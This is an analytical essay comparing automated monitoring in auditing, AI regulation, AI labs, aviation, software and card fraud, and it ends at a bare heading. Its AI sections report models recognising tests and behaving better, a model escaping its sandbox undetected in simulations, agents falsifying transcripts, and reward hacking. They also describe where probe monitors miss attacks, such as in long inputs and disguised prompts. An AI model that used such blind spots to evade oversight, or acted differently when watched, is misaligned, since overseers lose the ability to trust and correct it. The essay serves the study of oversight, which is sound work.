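Nobody can yet say whether the US amendments increased the use of software, because the first full round of audits under them isn't finished. When the UK's FRC issued its guidance, it said AI tools were already moving beyond experiments in some audits. Growth since then might have happened without the guidance, as language models improved and became cheaper. A convincing test would compare similar firms with and without the guidance, or measure use shortly before and after it for tools that hadn't otherwise changed.

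Internal auditors provide a rougher test of whether inspection slows adoption, because PCAOB inspectors don't review their work. Barr-Pulliam and colleagues conclude that internal auditors have an advantage in using these technologies because of the regulatory environment, better access to data and the way companies organise the work. If fear of inspectors were the main barrier, internal auditors should have adopted continuous auditing widely, but the surveys since 2006 found that they mostly hadn't. Inspection may explain why external auditors are further behind, but not most of the slow adoption overall.

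### What SOX 404 changed and what it left alone

SOX 404 is the best test of what happens when a rule requires the result and leaves the method open. Large US listed companies have had to comply since 2004, and an external auditor must give its own opinion on their controls.

Audit rules favour automated controls. Under AS 2201, the PCAOB's standard for audits of internal control over financial reporting, an auditor who has tested an automated control can often rely on that result in later years, after confirming that nobody has changed the program and that the company still properly controls who can change it. Manual controls don't get this treatment because people can become careless from one year to the next.

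After two decades under the law, KPMG's respondents had automated only 17% of their controls. Each company had to test hundreds of controls, but it could comply using samples, signatures and spreadsheets that its external auditor already accepted. Automating a control meant paying to build it and risking an argument with the auditor, and a manager could avoid both by adding another manual review.

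A requirement can still prompt automation where the manual method can't keep up, as it did at Siemens. AI labs are usually in this position. If a lab's agents complete a million runs a day and a person needs five minutes to read each one, reading them all would take about 83,000 hours a day. The lab would therefore have to automate if a rule required it to check every run, but not if the rule accepted a sample.

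### AI laws in Europe, California and New York

Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* explains that the US federal government doesn't regulate the development of frontier models (the most capable ones), but the EU, California and New York do. None of them requires a lab to run an AI monitor of the kind OpenAI uses.

| Rule | Who has to comply | What it requires | Position on automated monitoring |
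|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Makers and deployers of AI for uses such as hiring or credit scoring | Automatic logs; monitoring by deployers; monitoring by makers after sale | Requires automatic logs, silent on automatic review |
| EU AI Act, largest general-purpose models | Labs | Assess and reduce serious risks; report serious incidents | Silent |
| EU code of practice | Labs that sign it | A process for managing risk, with a choice of safeguards | Guiding |
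| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework; report incidents | Silent |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Similar to California's | Silent |

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring automation. A high-risk system must record events automatically throughout its life, and its maker and deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. The maker must also collect and analyse data on how the system performs after sale, and the deployer must monitor it according to the maker's instructions.

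Suppose a bank uses such a system to rank loan applications, and the maker instructs the bank to review 50 rejected applications a month. An employee could do that with a spreadsheet. The Act guarantees that the bank has records to check, which solves part of the data problem, but the maker's instructions largely determine how thoroughly the bank checks them. A maker that wants to sell to small banks has a reason to keep those instructions undemanding.

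The Act originally applied most of these duties from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, partly because the supporting technical standards weren't ready. Many agents, such as ordinary coding agents, fall outside these duties anyway because they aren't high-risk uses under the Act.

Labs with the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives labs one way to show they comply, though Meta declined to sign it. The code lists monitoring and filtering a model's inputs and outputs among the safeguards a lab may choose. It also mentions new methods, such as making a model's chain of thought more transparent.

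California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company gets around its oversight. They must normally report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. These include cases where a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if the deception raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours.

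A lab can report this kind of deception only if it notices it. If one lab monitors every session and finds three incidents, while another reads very little and finds none, the first lab looks worse. Both still have to publish how they identify incidents, so outsiders can criticise their methods. But the state would need to know how thoroughly each lab looked to compare the two counts.

### The White House accord

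On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (through its AI business, xAI) signed a set of voluntary commitments with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that these include controls to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of models. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", and the government announced no means of enforcing them.

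The September text had no dates. In December the companies agreed to some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Due by | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring minimum internal standards for the controls into effect, and try to convene independent board members to check compliance |

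Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire one on 30 December and receive its first report in 2028 without missing a deadline.

The accord also doesn't specify who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. A firm might help design a lab's controls, agree to examine only a few of them and then issue a favourable report. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) also calls for rules for auditors, partly to protect careful firms from cheaper, less careful competitors. Both articles come from people whose firms sell assessments and would gain from rules that favour established auditors. Their point about undefined terms is still correct, as the accord's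 text shows.

Congress made the SOX 404 assessment compulsory, external auditors must register with the PCAOB, and investors see an adverse opinion. The accord has none of these. If SOX 404 still left most controls manual, a voluntary accord is unlikely by itself to push a reluctant company into monitoring. A bill in Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would go further than the accord, with independent audits and security testing for frontier systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*.

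### What would count as adequate monitoring

None of these laws or commitments sets a minimum for how well an AI monitor must work. A lab could "monitor" alignment by checking every session with a probe and having a person look at serious alerts within 30 minutes, or by having someone read 200 sessions a quarter. If one session in 10,000 goes badly wrong, the person reading 200 has about a 2% chance of seeing one.

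Auditing standards don't set a sample size, but they do give auditors a benchmark: the largest error the accounts could contain without misleading readers. AI monitoring has no agreed equivalent. A regulator could create one by setting the share of serious incidents a monitor may miss, the activity it must cover and how quickly someone must respond. A lab might then have to show that its monitoring catches 95% of planted incidents of a stated severity, across all internal agents, and that someone responds within an hour.

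A fixed target would have drawbacks. Labs could tune their monitors to the planted incidents, and a target that suits coding agents might be useless for a model that advises patients. Some monitors would also pass and then fail months later, after a new model learned to reason differently. A regulator could avoid some of these problems by requiring labs to set and publish their own targets, explain them and let an outsider test the results. Readers could then compare the targets even if nobody agreed on the right one.

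Private standards may fill the gap sooner for companies that sell AI agents. Desai describes a joint offering from the AICPA and AIUC, an organisation that certifies AI agents. The offering combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's security and similar controls, with technical tests of the agents that AIUC repeats every quarter. Customers could ask suppliers for this certificate before a law requires it. However, a supplier could pass the quarterly tests without monitoring its agents between them.

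### Predictions for labs and deployers

All six signers will probably hire an auditor on time, because it is cheap and missing the deadline would be embarrassing. Their minimum standards will mostly describe what each company already does, so OpenAI's will look strict and some of the others' won't. The first auditors will probably check whether a lab has a monitoring process and follows it, and few will measure how many incidents the monitor misses. This prediction is wrong if most of the first published standards include a minimum detection rate.

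The first auditors' requirements may last a long time. If their templates include the percentage of sessions a lab monitors, labs will track and raise that percentage for years, much as companies shaped their SOX testing to suit their auditors. Labs will find it harder to get credit for using probes, which read a model's internal states. An auditor can follow the reasoning in a transcript, but a probe's score gives an auditor little to check. Labs will therefore keep using probes internally and show auditors transcripts, human reviews and written procedures until an auditor or regulator states what evidence about a probe it would accept.

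Most deployers will remain under rules that don't address automated evidence. That omission should discourage automation less than it did in auditing, because no inspector will ask why a company relied on its vendor's monitor, but it also gives deployers no reason to do more. European deployers with high-risk systems will keep the required logs and assign someone to review them, but many will read only the sample that the maker's instructions call for. Large customers will achieve more by requiring monitoring in their contracts, since a supplier that could lose a sale has a reason to act before any regulator gets involved.

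## Proving that a monitor works, with interpretability as the hard case

Before anyone relies on a monitor, someone should show that it detects what it is meant to detect. Audit firms routinely test their software this way, but they have hardly begun to measure whether it improves their audits. AI labs struggle even to show that a monitor works, especially one that uses a model's internal states.

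### What audit firms test and what they don't measure

In 2024, the UK's Financial Reporting Council asked the six largest audit firms how they approve automated tools. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (June 2025) found that all six firms tested tools before using them on audits. A firm might compare a tool's output with the output it expected, or review the tool's code. Firms often ran a pilot as well, sometimes on lower-risk audits.

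Only two firms recorded a tool's limits in the certification template, the form that documents its approval. The others said they put such warnings in separate training and guidance. An auditor who skipped the training might pick an approved tool without learning, for example, that it can't handle accounts in two currencies.

None of the firms formally measured how the tools affected audit quality. They counted how many audit teams used the more popular tools, but typically to manage software licences. Firms were planning better measures in 2024, so practice may have improved since.

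The FRC's *Audit Thematic Reviews* page lists a 2017 review that found data analytics could improve audit quality, and a 2020 review of whether technology does improve it. Seven years after the 2017 review, the largest firms still had no formal way to answer that question.

A tool can work as designed without helping. Suppose software flags 500 unusual entries in a company's accounts, and auditors find two errors among them. If they would have found the same two errors by checking a sample of entries, the software didn't improve the audit. A firm could test for this by planting errors in copies of old accounts and comparing how many each method catches, but no client pays for the staff time.

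Without such a comparison, it is hard to argue for wider use. A partner deciding whether to extend a tool from 50 audits to 500 can look up the licence fee and the training hours, but has only a usage count to judge the benefits by, and that count would be high at any firm that made the tool compulsory. The FRC's inspectors still saw more of the tools each year, but a sceptical audit team has little reason to change its methods without proof that the tools help.

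### Why AI monitors are harder to validate

An auditor can test a duplicate-invoice check by entering 100 duplicates that closely resemble real ones and counting the alerts. A monitor for an AI agent is harder to test this way, because the agent might behave differently during a test and the lab has few real cases of serious misbehaviour to copy.

Suppose a lab knows of five occasions when an agent tried to send files to an outside server, and its monitor flagged all five. A monitor that missed 45% of such attempts would have a 5% chance of catching all five, so this record is weak evidence that the monitor is reliable. To show with the same confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 1%, the lab would need about 300 cases with no misses.

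Labs therefore stage the cases, and the result depends heavily on how they do it. In AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the same monitor missed from 0.2% to 23% of successful staged attacks, depending on how researchers had generated them, so a lab could honestly publish either figure.

Models also increasingly recognise tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. Removing passages about being tested raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. If a model recognises that it may be in a test, a lab using it to test a monitor may therefore see less misbehaviour than real users will, and perhaps different kinds.

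A new model can also make an old test obsolete. The FRC found that most audit firms recertify a tool only when someone changes it, although one firm also requires recertification at least every three years. For an AI monitor, a change to the agent matters as much as a change to the monitor. If a lab adopts a new model every three months and immediately starts a six-week validation, it will have validation results for its current model only about half the time.

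OpenAI's research on chains of thought shows that such evidence can quickly become outdated. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning. This was reassuring because a model without that control will struggle to keep anything out of its reasoning. In November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can increase a model's control over its reasoning. Better pretraining, the initial stage of training in which a model learns to predict text, helps it solve problems without writing the reasoning down. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect proxies for how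 well a monitor would do. Even if the March finding was right about the models of the time, it may not hold for later ones.

### Which properties are weakening

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. It adds that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make monitoring possible while testing models before release, and found that many were weakening, some faster than expected.

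A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives figures from the study:

- **Dependence on written reasoning.** Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed problems worth about six minutes. A monitor that reads reasoning may have less to read, even on fairly hard tasks.
- **Lack of control over that reasoning.** Recent models are better at controlling what they write when researchers tell them to, though they still struggle over tens of thousands of words. The study doesn't show how often models do this in ordinary use.
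- **Visible misbehaviour.** In a simulation where the monitor saw only actions, Claude Mythos 5.2 left its sandbox undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models.
- **Consistency between tests and real use.** In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs.

The 45% figure comes from tests of a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards off, in the weakest of the simulated sandboxes. It excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Including those, the model escaped undetected in about 16% of runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complex steps.

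AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate the problem, and both have reported it. According to 凤凰网科技, DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon less monitorable than its predecessors, and OpenAI found a marked decline in how well monitors can use GPT-6 Astra's reasoning.

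As a model's written reasoning becomes less reliable, monitoring its activations becomes more attractive, because the model has to compute them whether or not it writes anything down. But *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 25 experts, concludes that methods based on internal states are not yet mature enough to make up for oversight lost elsewhere.

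### How researchers train and run a probe

The simplest of Google DeepMind's cyberattack probes averages a weighted sum of activations over all the tokens (words or word fragments) in a request. Kramár and colleagues describe how the company trained its probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash:

1. Specialists label example requests as attacks or harmless. Harmless examples include security questions that look like attacks, such as a request to explain a famous data breach.
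2. Researchers run each example through the model and save the activations from one layer near the middle.
3. An algorithm adjusts the weights to separate the two groups. If *s* is the averaged score and *b* a constant, the probe's estimate that a request is an attack is *p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s* + *b*)). The penalty for an attack is −ln *p*, which is about 0.1 if the probe gives it 90% and 2.3 if it gives it 10%. Confident mistakes therefore change the weights most.
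4. Researchers choose the threshold on a second set of examples and measure errors on a third, which deliberately includes unfamiliar kinds of input.

Averaging a probe's scores across tokens fails on long inputs. Suppose someone places a 50-token harmful request that scores +4 per token among 100,000 tokens that score −1 each. The average is almost exactly −1, so the probe lets the request through. In Google's tests, a simple averaging probe missed 99% of attacks in long inputs.

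A better design averages over short windows, such as ten tokens, and uses the highest average. The harmful passage then scores about +4 however much text surrounds it. But a longer input has more windows that could cause a false alarm. If each window independently had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a false alarm, an input of 900,000 tokens would have a 59% chance of at least one. One design that relied on the highest scores wrongly flagged 82% of harmless long inputs.

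### How accurate Google's probes were

Kramár and colleagues chose a probe that uses short windows and gives more weight to the tokens that matter most. They compared it with the simple probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash as a language-model monitor.

| Error | Simple probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests wrongly flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long inputs wrongly flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
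| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 11% | 7% | 14% |
| Short attacks missed | 14% | 9% | 9% |
| Attacks in long inputs missed | 99% | 3% | 6% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation missed | 63% | 26% | 14% |
| Attacks using known jailbreaks missed | 70% | 2% | 9% |
| Attacks that another model had disguised missed | 48% | 42% | 21% |

The selected probe did about as well as Flash on short attacks and better on long ones, although its training data included no long inputs. It missed about twice as many of the attacks that developed over a conversation or that another model had disguised. A probe can therefore work well on one unfamiliar kind of input and badly on another, and a single accuracy figure would not show the difference.

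Training on long inputs also worked, but it cost 22 times as much. Probes with the same design and training data also varied considerably in performance depending on their random starting weights. Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times and kept the version that did best on the validation examples, but another version often did much better on the final test. A lab therefore has to validate the particular probe it will use, not just the design.

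The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language-model monitors. Combining the selected probe with Flash gave a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Public versions of Gemini already run such probes, but these results are for an older model. Each new Gemini needs probes trained on its own activations.

### How Anthropic tested its probe-based system

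Anthropic validated its latest Constitutional Classifiers partly through shadow deployment, which means running them on real customer traffic without letting them block anyone. Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.05% refusal rate this way. Because nearly all of this traffic is harmless, the rate is a good estimate of how often the system would wrongly refuse a request. Shadow deployment can't measure how many harmful requests the system misses, because nobody knows which requests are harmful.

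To look for misses, Anthropic had people attack the system for more than 1,700 hours. None found a method that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions about weapons. This is strong evidence, but how strong depends on who the attackers were. Paid testers had also failed to find such a method against an earlier two-stage design without probes, but experts outside the paid programme found one, using automated tools and considerable effort.

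### What sparse autoencoders add

A probe detects one property that somebody chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder is meant to split a model's activations into many features that people can name, including some that nobody thought to look for.

It is a small network with two halves. The first turns the activations at one token, perhaps 4,000 numbers, into a much longer list of feature strengths, perhaps 100,000. The second half rebuilds the activations by adding up a fixed pattern for each feature, multiplied by its strength:

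activations ≈ *a*₁**d**₁ + *a*₂**d**₂ + *a*₃**d**₃ + …

Here each *a* is a strength and each **d** is a pattern. Training pushes the network to rebuild the activations accurately while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero, so only a few dozen features describe any one token. Researchers then read the passages in which a feature is strongest. If most of those passages concern forged documents, the researchers might name the feature "forgery".

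These names could help a reviewer understand an alert. If a probe for weapons requests flags a conversation, and the strongest features concern medieval sieges, the reviewer has reason to suspect a false alarm. But the names are guesses, and a feature that researchers call "deception" might also be strong in spy novels. The rebuilt activations are also approximate, and the lost part may contain information the monitor needs.

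In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that probes built on sparse autoencoder features did worse than ordinary probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar inputs, and it cut back its research on sparse autoencoders. For a known harm with plenty of labelled examples, a lab has little reason to add the extra step of using a sparse autoencoder. Sparse autoencoders may still be useful for exploring a model when nobody knows what to look for, but this use is harder to validate because there is no list of correct answers to check the features against.

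### Beyond filtering requests

Probes have also begun to detect misbehaviour by agents. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that probes detect it in real time. Goodfire benefits from such results because it sells interpretability tools, but OpenAI also uses probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring.

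*Detection Without Correction* (2026) reported less encouraging results for probes that detect hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. In every model above 410 million parameters, which is very small by current standards, the model's own confidence in its answer detected hallucinations about as well as a probe did, or better. Altering the activations failed to correct the errors in all seven models tested. The probe's remaining advantage was that it can raise a warning before the model writes anything. That could matter for medical advice, but it is a narrower benefit than better detection.

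Investigators made little use of interpretability after the Hugging Face incident. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that METR's 91-page report never mentions activations or interpretability. Its investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. Of the transcripts METR evaluated, about 7% had parts that agents had successfully falsified. Activation records might have provided a separate check, but METR couldn't run the main model involved. Suitable tools were also scarce. Henry quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", including those of agents that reason at length.

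### Barriers specific to interpretability

Outside evaluators usually can't get a model's activations. A lab can show them transcripts fairly easily, but to measure activations they need the model's weights or a special connection to a running copy. Apollo Research argues that evaluators should get activations by default where a model may be hiding its awareness of a test, and that protected environments could keep the weights safe. The EU's code of practice already counts activations, where appropriate, as part of adequate access for a lab's in-house evaluators, and Apollo wants outsiders to have equivalent access. Apollo does such evaluations and would benefit from this change, but outsiders do have less access than in-house evaluators.

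Access is of little use without people who can interpret the results. Most machine-learning engineers could train a simple probe, but it takes more specialised skill to find out why the probe fails on a new kind of conversation, or whether a feature is labelled correctly. Outside evaluators compete for these specialists with the labs, which can usually pay more.

Nobody has agreed on what would prove that a monitor works. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes six claims for independent evaluators to test inside a lab, including whether monitors cover all internal use, whether they would detect an agent operating outside the lab's control, and whether the monitors can themselves be trusted. These claims would give evaluators a common starting point, but they could still disagree about how to weigh false alarms against missed attacks. Google's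 researchers counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. On their combined measure, the selected probe had an error of 2.64%, close to Flash's 2.04%, although it missed twice as many disguised attacks. That weighting makes sense for a product in which almost every request is harmless, but a regulator worried about rare, severe attacks might give missed attacks more weight and find a much larger gap between the two monitors.

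The most interesting interpretability findings are also the hardest for outsiders to check. Apollo reports that Anthropic found internal signs of test awareness in Claude Mythos Preview 6.5% of the time, while the model mentioned being tested in writing only 0.8% of the time. Nobody can confirm the unwritten cases from transcripts. By contrast, an investigator can check a reward-hacking alert by seeing whether the agent deleted the test.

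Anthropic also found that when it suppressed the internal patterns associated with this awareness, some forms of misbehaviour became more common. The patterns therefore probably influence what the model does, although suppressing them may have disturbed something else. To find out, an outside evaluator would have to repeat the experiment, which requires being able to alter the model's activations while it runs.

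### The case for using probes anyway

A lab can reasonably use a probe without overcoming these barriers. If a probe uses almost no compute and passes its alerts to a stronger monitor, it only has to select sessions for closer review better than chance would. The lab doesn't have to use it to explain the model or persuade a regulator. For narrow tasks such as detecting requests for cyberattacks, labs can measure a probe's errors on labelled examples. Taylor and colleagues distinguish simple probes, which have begun to enter production, from more advanced techniques that remain experimental.

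This argument is convincing for a probe that adds to existing checks, but weaker for one that selects which sessions the other monitors review. If the probe forwards only 80% of bad sessions, even a perfect second stage can't catch the other 20%.

Cheap tools can also spread without anyone finding out how much they help, as they did in audit firms. Those firms counted licences, and a lab might similarly count the sessions its probe scans. The lab would learn more by switching the probe off in a test and counting how many planted incidents the remaining monitors miss.

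### Which uses will spread first

Labs will first extend probes to other kinds of misuse for which they have many labelled examples. Next, they will probably use probes to detect reward hacking during training, because engineers can often check an alert against the code and the work directly improves the next model. In both cases, labs will retrain the probes for each new model and let a language model or a person make most of the final decisions.

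Labs will be slower to adopt activations for judging whether a model recognised a test or concealed its aims. This use could become common in pre-release testing as written reasoning becomes less reliable, but activations would mostly serve as supporting evidence. Labs could start using them in incident investigations fairly soon if they keep a working copy of every model they run, including research models. Sparse autoencoders will probably remain tools for research and audits, since a probe usually costs less to train when a lab knows what it wants to detect.

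Few deployers will train their own probes. Those that run open-weight models may use probes from the developer or a security company, but will need to retest them after any further training of the model. Deployers of hosted models will seldom see the error rates of the probes their lab runs.

Labs will be slowest to use activations as their main evidence that a model is safe to release. That would require outside evaluators with access to the activations, and some agreement on how many misses are acceptable. This prediction is wrong if, by the end of 2027, a leading lab releases a model whose reasoning it can no longer monitor and relies mainly on the model's activations to show that it is safe.

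## Fields where automated monitoring did spread

Some industries adopted automated monitoring despite problems with cost, data and false alarms similar to those that held auditors back. Airlines analyse data from routine flights, software companies scan new code for bugs, card issuers check purchases for fraud, and banks screen payments for money laundering. These four fields differ in who loses money when a problem goes unnoticed and in what the law requires, so comparing them helps show which barriers matter most.

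### Airline flight data

Flight-data monitoring uses recordings from ordinary flights to find problems before they cause a crash. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1997), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes how it works. A recorder on the aircraft can store hundreds of measurements. Software on the ground compares them with the airline's limits for 40 to 80 kinds of event, such as descending too fast before landing, and a team investigates whatever exceeds a limit. One airline found that its pilots descended unusually steeply towards one runway because air traffic control had set the approach too high. The airline told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, and the approach was changed.

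British Airways began a flight-data monitoring programme in 1962. By 1997 about 33 airlines outside the US had one, but only four US airlines did. The main obstacle in the US was fear of how others would use the data. Pilots worried that the FAA or their employer would punish them for mistakes the recorder revealed, and airlines worried that journalists and opposing lawyers would get hold of the recordings.

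Money was less of a problem, at least for large fleets. An FAA contractor estimated that monitoring 50 aircraft would cost $759,000 a year and save $1.65 million. About 90% of that saving would come from fuel and engine maintenance, and only $165,000 from fewer accidents, so the programme would have lost money on safety alone. With 15 aircraft, the estimated net gain was $11,800. GAO could not verify these preliminary figures.

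Airlines won over their pilots through agreements with the unions. The airline typically promised to remove identifying details, usually within seven days, and not to use the data to discipline anyone. The FAA bought recorders for 15 aircraft at each of three airlines and required a union agreement for full participation.

The FAA had promised in a 1995 letter not to use the data for enforcement, but airlines and pilots wanted a binding rule and said they would otherwise stop taking part. The first draft of the rule let the FAA use the data for "remedial" enforcement, but the agency removed that provision after most commenters objected. The final rule, *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), bars the FAA from using data from an approved programme against the airline or its staff, except for criminal or deliberate acts. In return, the airline must follow an approved plan, share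 summary data and correct the problems it finds. The FAA can still punish violations its own inspectors discover.

Twelve US operators had programmes when the FAA issued the rule, up from four in 1997, so use was already growing under the union agreements and the 1995 letter. By the time of FAA's *Voluntary Safety Programs* (2011), 33 of 94 airlines (35%) had one, and those 33 operated about three-quarters of the aircraft. The airlines without programmes gave 76 reasons, of which 17 were about small size or limited resources, 14 about cost, 14 about aircraft that lacked suitable equipment and only four about disagreements with unions. Legal protection did not lower the price of the equipment for small airlines. GAO also reported in 2010 that concern about sanctions, along with equipment costs, still kept some airlines out of voluntary safety programmes.

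FAA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) counts 57 existing monitoring programmes, all still voluntary. The largest pilots' union now supports them, and its safety chair wrote that the approved plans help build pilots' trust (Jangelis, 2026). Other countries made monitoring a legal duty while protecting pilots from punishment. Flight Safety Digest's *Wealth of Guidance and Experience Encourage Wider Adoption of FOQA* (2004) reported that non-punitive monitoring was to become an international standard for some commercial aircraft in January 2005. UK CAA's *ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring-aeroplanes* requires non-punitive monitoring programmes for aeroplanes above 27,000 kg.

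There is some evidence that the monitoring improves flying. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that the rate of unstable approaches among business-jet operators in a shared programme fell from 12.8% in 2006 to 4.5% in 2009. An approach is unstable if the aircraft is outside set limits shortly before landing. More operators joined during those years, so part of the fall may be due to the change in membership. Darby (2013) reports a further improvement in 2011, but also continuing concern that crews were landing from unstable approaches when they should have climbed away and tried again.

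Good data also did not prevent the collision between an army helicopter and an airliner near Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people. FlightGlobal reported that investigators found 15,214 close encounters between helicopters and commercial aircraft near the airport from October 2021 to December 2024, in a voluntary reporting system that the FAA could have consulted at any time. According to the Washington Examiner, the agency had largely reviewed such events one at a time to see whether anyone had broken a rule. The FAA had protected airlines and their pilots from punishment, but the Examiner reported that some of the agency's own staff feared retaliation for filing reports. *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), by the NTSB, the US accident investigation board, adds that the Army had no flight-data monitoring for helicopters near major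 airports.

### Bug-finding software at Google and Facebook

Static analysis tools check code for likely bugs without running it. Google and Facebook both first showed the warnings to developers in a separate list, but this worked poorly. They then moved the warnings into code review, where a colleague checks each change before it joins the company's shared code.

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes three failed attempts to introduce the tool FindBugs. The first, in 2006, scanned all of Google's Java code every night and put the results on a web page that few developers visited. Next, staff sorted the warnings by hand and filed bug reports. In 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week on the backlog but fixed only 16% of the warnings they reviewed. Many of the other warnings were correct but not important enough to act on.

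Facebook had a similar experience with its code analyser, Infer. It first ran Infer overnight and assigned 20 to 30 of the resulting issues to suitable developers, who fixed almost none. When the company instead showed warnings during code review, developers fixed more than 70% of them.

| Where developers saw the warnings | What they did |
|---|---|
| Google, separate list (2009) | Fixed 640 of the 3,954 warnings they reviewed, or 16% |
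| Facebook, separate list | Fixed close to 0% |
| Facebook, during code review | Fixed more than 70% |
| Google, during code review (2018) | Clicked "Please fix" over 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" 250 times |

Google's last row is not a fix rate, because developers could ignore a warning without clicking anything. The Facebook comparison is the most informative, because the analyser and its estimated false-alarm rate stayed the same. Developers told the Infer team that a warning about old code made them drop their current work and recall other code, which often wasn't theirs. During review, they were already thinking about the change. But the bugs also differed, since old code had usually been running for a while without obvious trouble, so developers had less reason to fix it.

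Moving the warnings into code review was not enough by itself. Google's third attempt with FindBugs had already done that, and Google dropped it in 2011, partly because false alarms had made developers stop trusting it. In the later system, if more than about 10% of the clicks on a check were "Not useful", the team switched that check off until its author improved it. Google counted a warning as a false alarm whenever the developer did nothing about it, even if the warning was right. One check correctly reported a formatting mistake, yet about once a week a developer complained that it was wrong. The complaints stopped after the team rewrote the message.

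Some checks at Google stopped code from compiling. Before switching on such a check, the team fixed every existing instance of the bug it detected, so developers never faced a backlog. A check could block code only if it raised no false alarms and the bug was easy to fix.

Managers at Google typically did not require anyone to use these tools. Developers had their own reason to use them, since a bug caught in review takes minutes to fix and one found after release can take days. The oversight is useful but narrow, because Google kept mostly to simple checks and neither company can count the bugs that nobody has found. Wider use also produces more warnings. Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) reports that an engineer can easily have hundreds of tasks waiting, and that noisy, minor ones can hide an important one.

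### Payment-card fraud

When someone pays by card, the card's issuer, usually a bank, receives a request to approve the payment. Fraud software scores the request in a fraction of a second by comparing it with the cardholder's earlier purchases and known fraud patterns. The issuer can then approve the payment, decline it or ask the cardholder to confirm it.

US law has limited a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit-card purchases to $50 since the early 1970s, and issuers commonly waive even that. Issuers and merchants therefore bear most of the loss. Merchants often pay for fraud in online purchases, but an issuer that prevents fraud in a shop usually saves itself money.

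Electronic approval gave card issuers the data for monitoring and a point at which to act on it. In the early 1990s they could also buy software that learned from past fraud, such as Falcon, which HNC Software introduced in 1992. An issuer could add the software's fraud score to a decision it was already making, without connecting dozens of systems or persuading staff to open another screen.

Issuers can also measure the benefit, because customers dispute purchases they didn't make. Suppose an issuer installs new software for a random half of its accounts. If fraud losses over the next year are $3 million in that half and $5 million in the other, the software has saved about $2 million and would save about $4 million across all accounts. The issuer can compare that saving with the licence fee and the sales it lost by declining honest customers.

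Reviewing alerts also takes little effort. When the issuer texts a customer to ask "Did you make this purchase?", the customer usually knows and can settle the alert in seconds, without an analyst.

UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, reported in its *Annual Fraud Report 2024* that its members stopped £1.25 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2023, or 64p of every £1 criminals tried to steal. The figure covers cards, cheques and online banking, and relies on banks' estimates of what blocked payments would have cost. Fraudsters also adapt by persuading customers to send the money themselves. Victims of these bank-transfer scams often bore the loss until October 2024, when UK rules began to require banks to reimburse most of them, which gave banks a stronger financial reason to detect these scams too.

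### Money laundering

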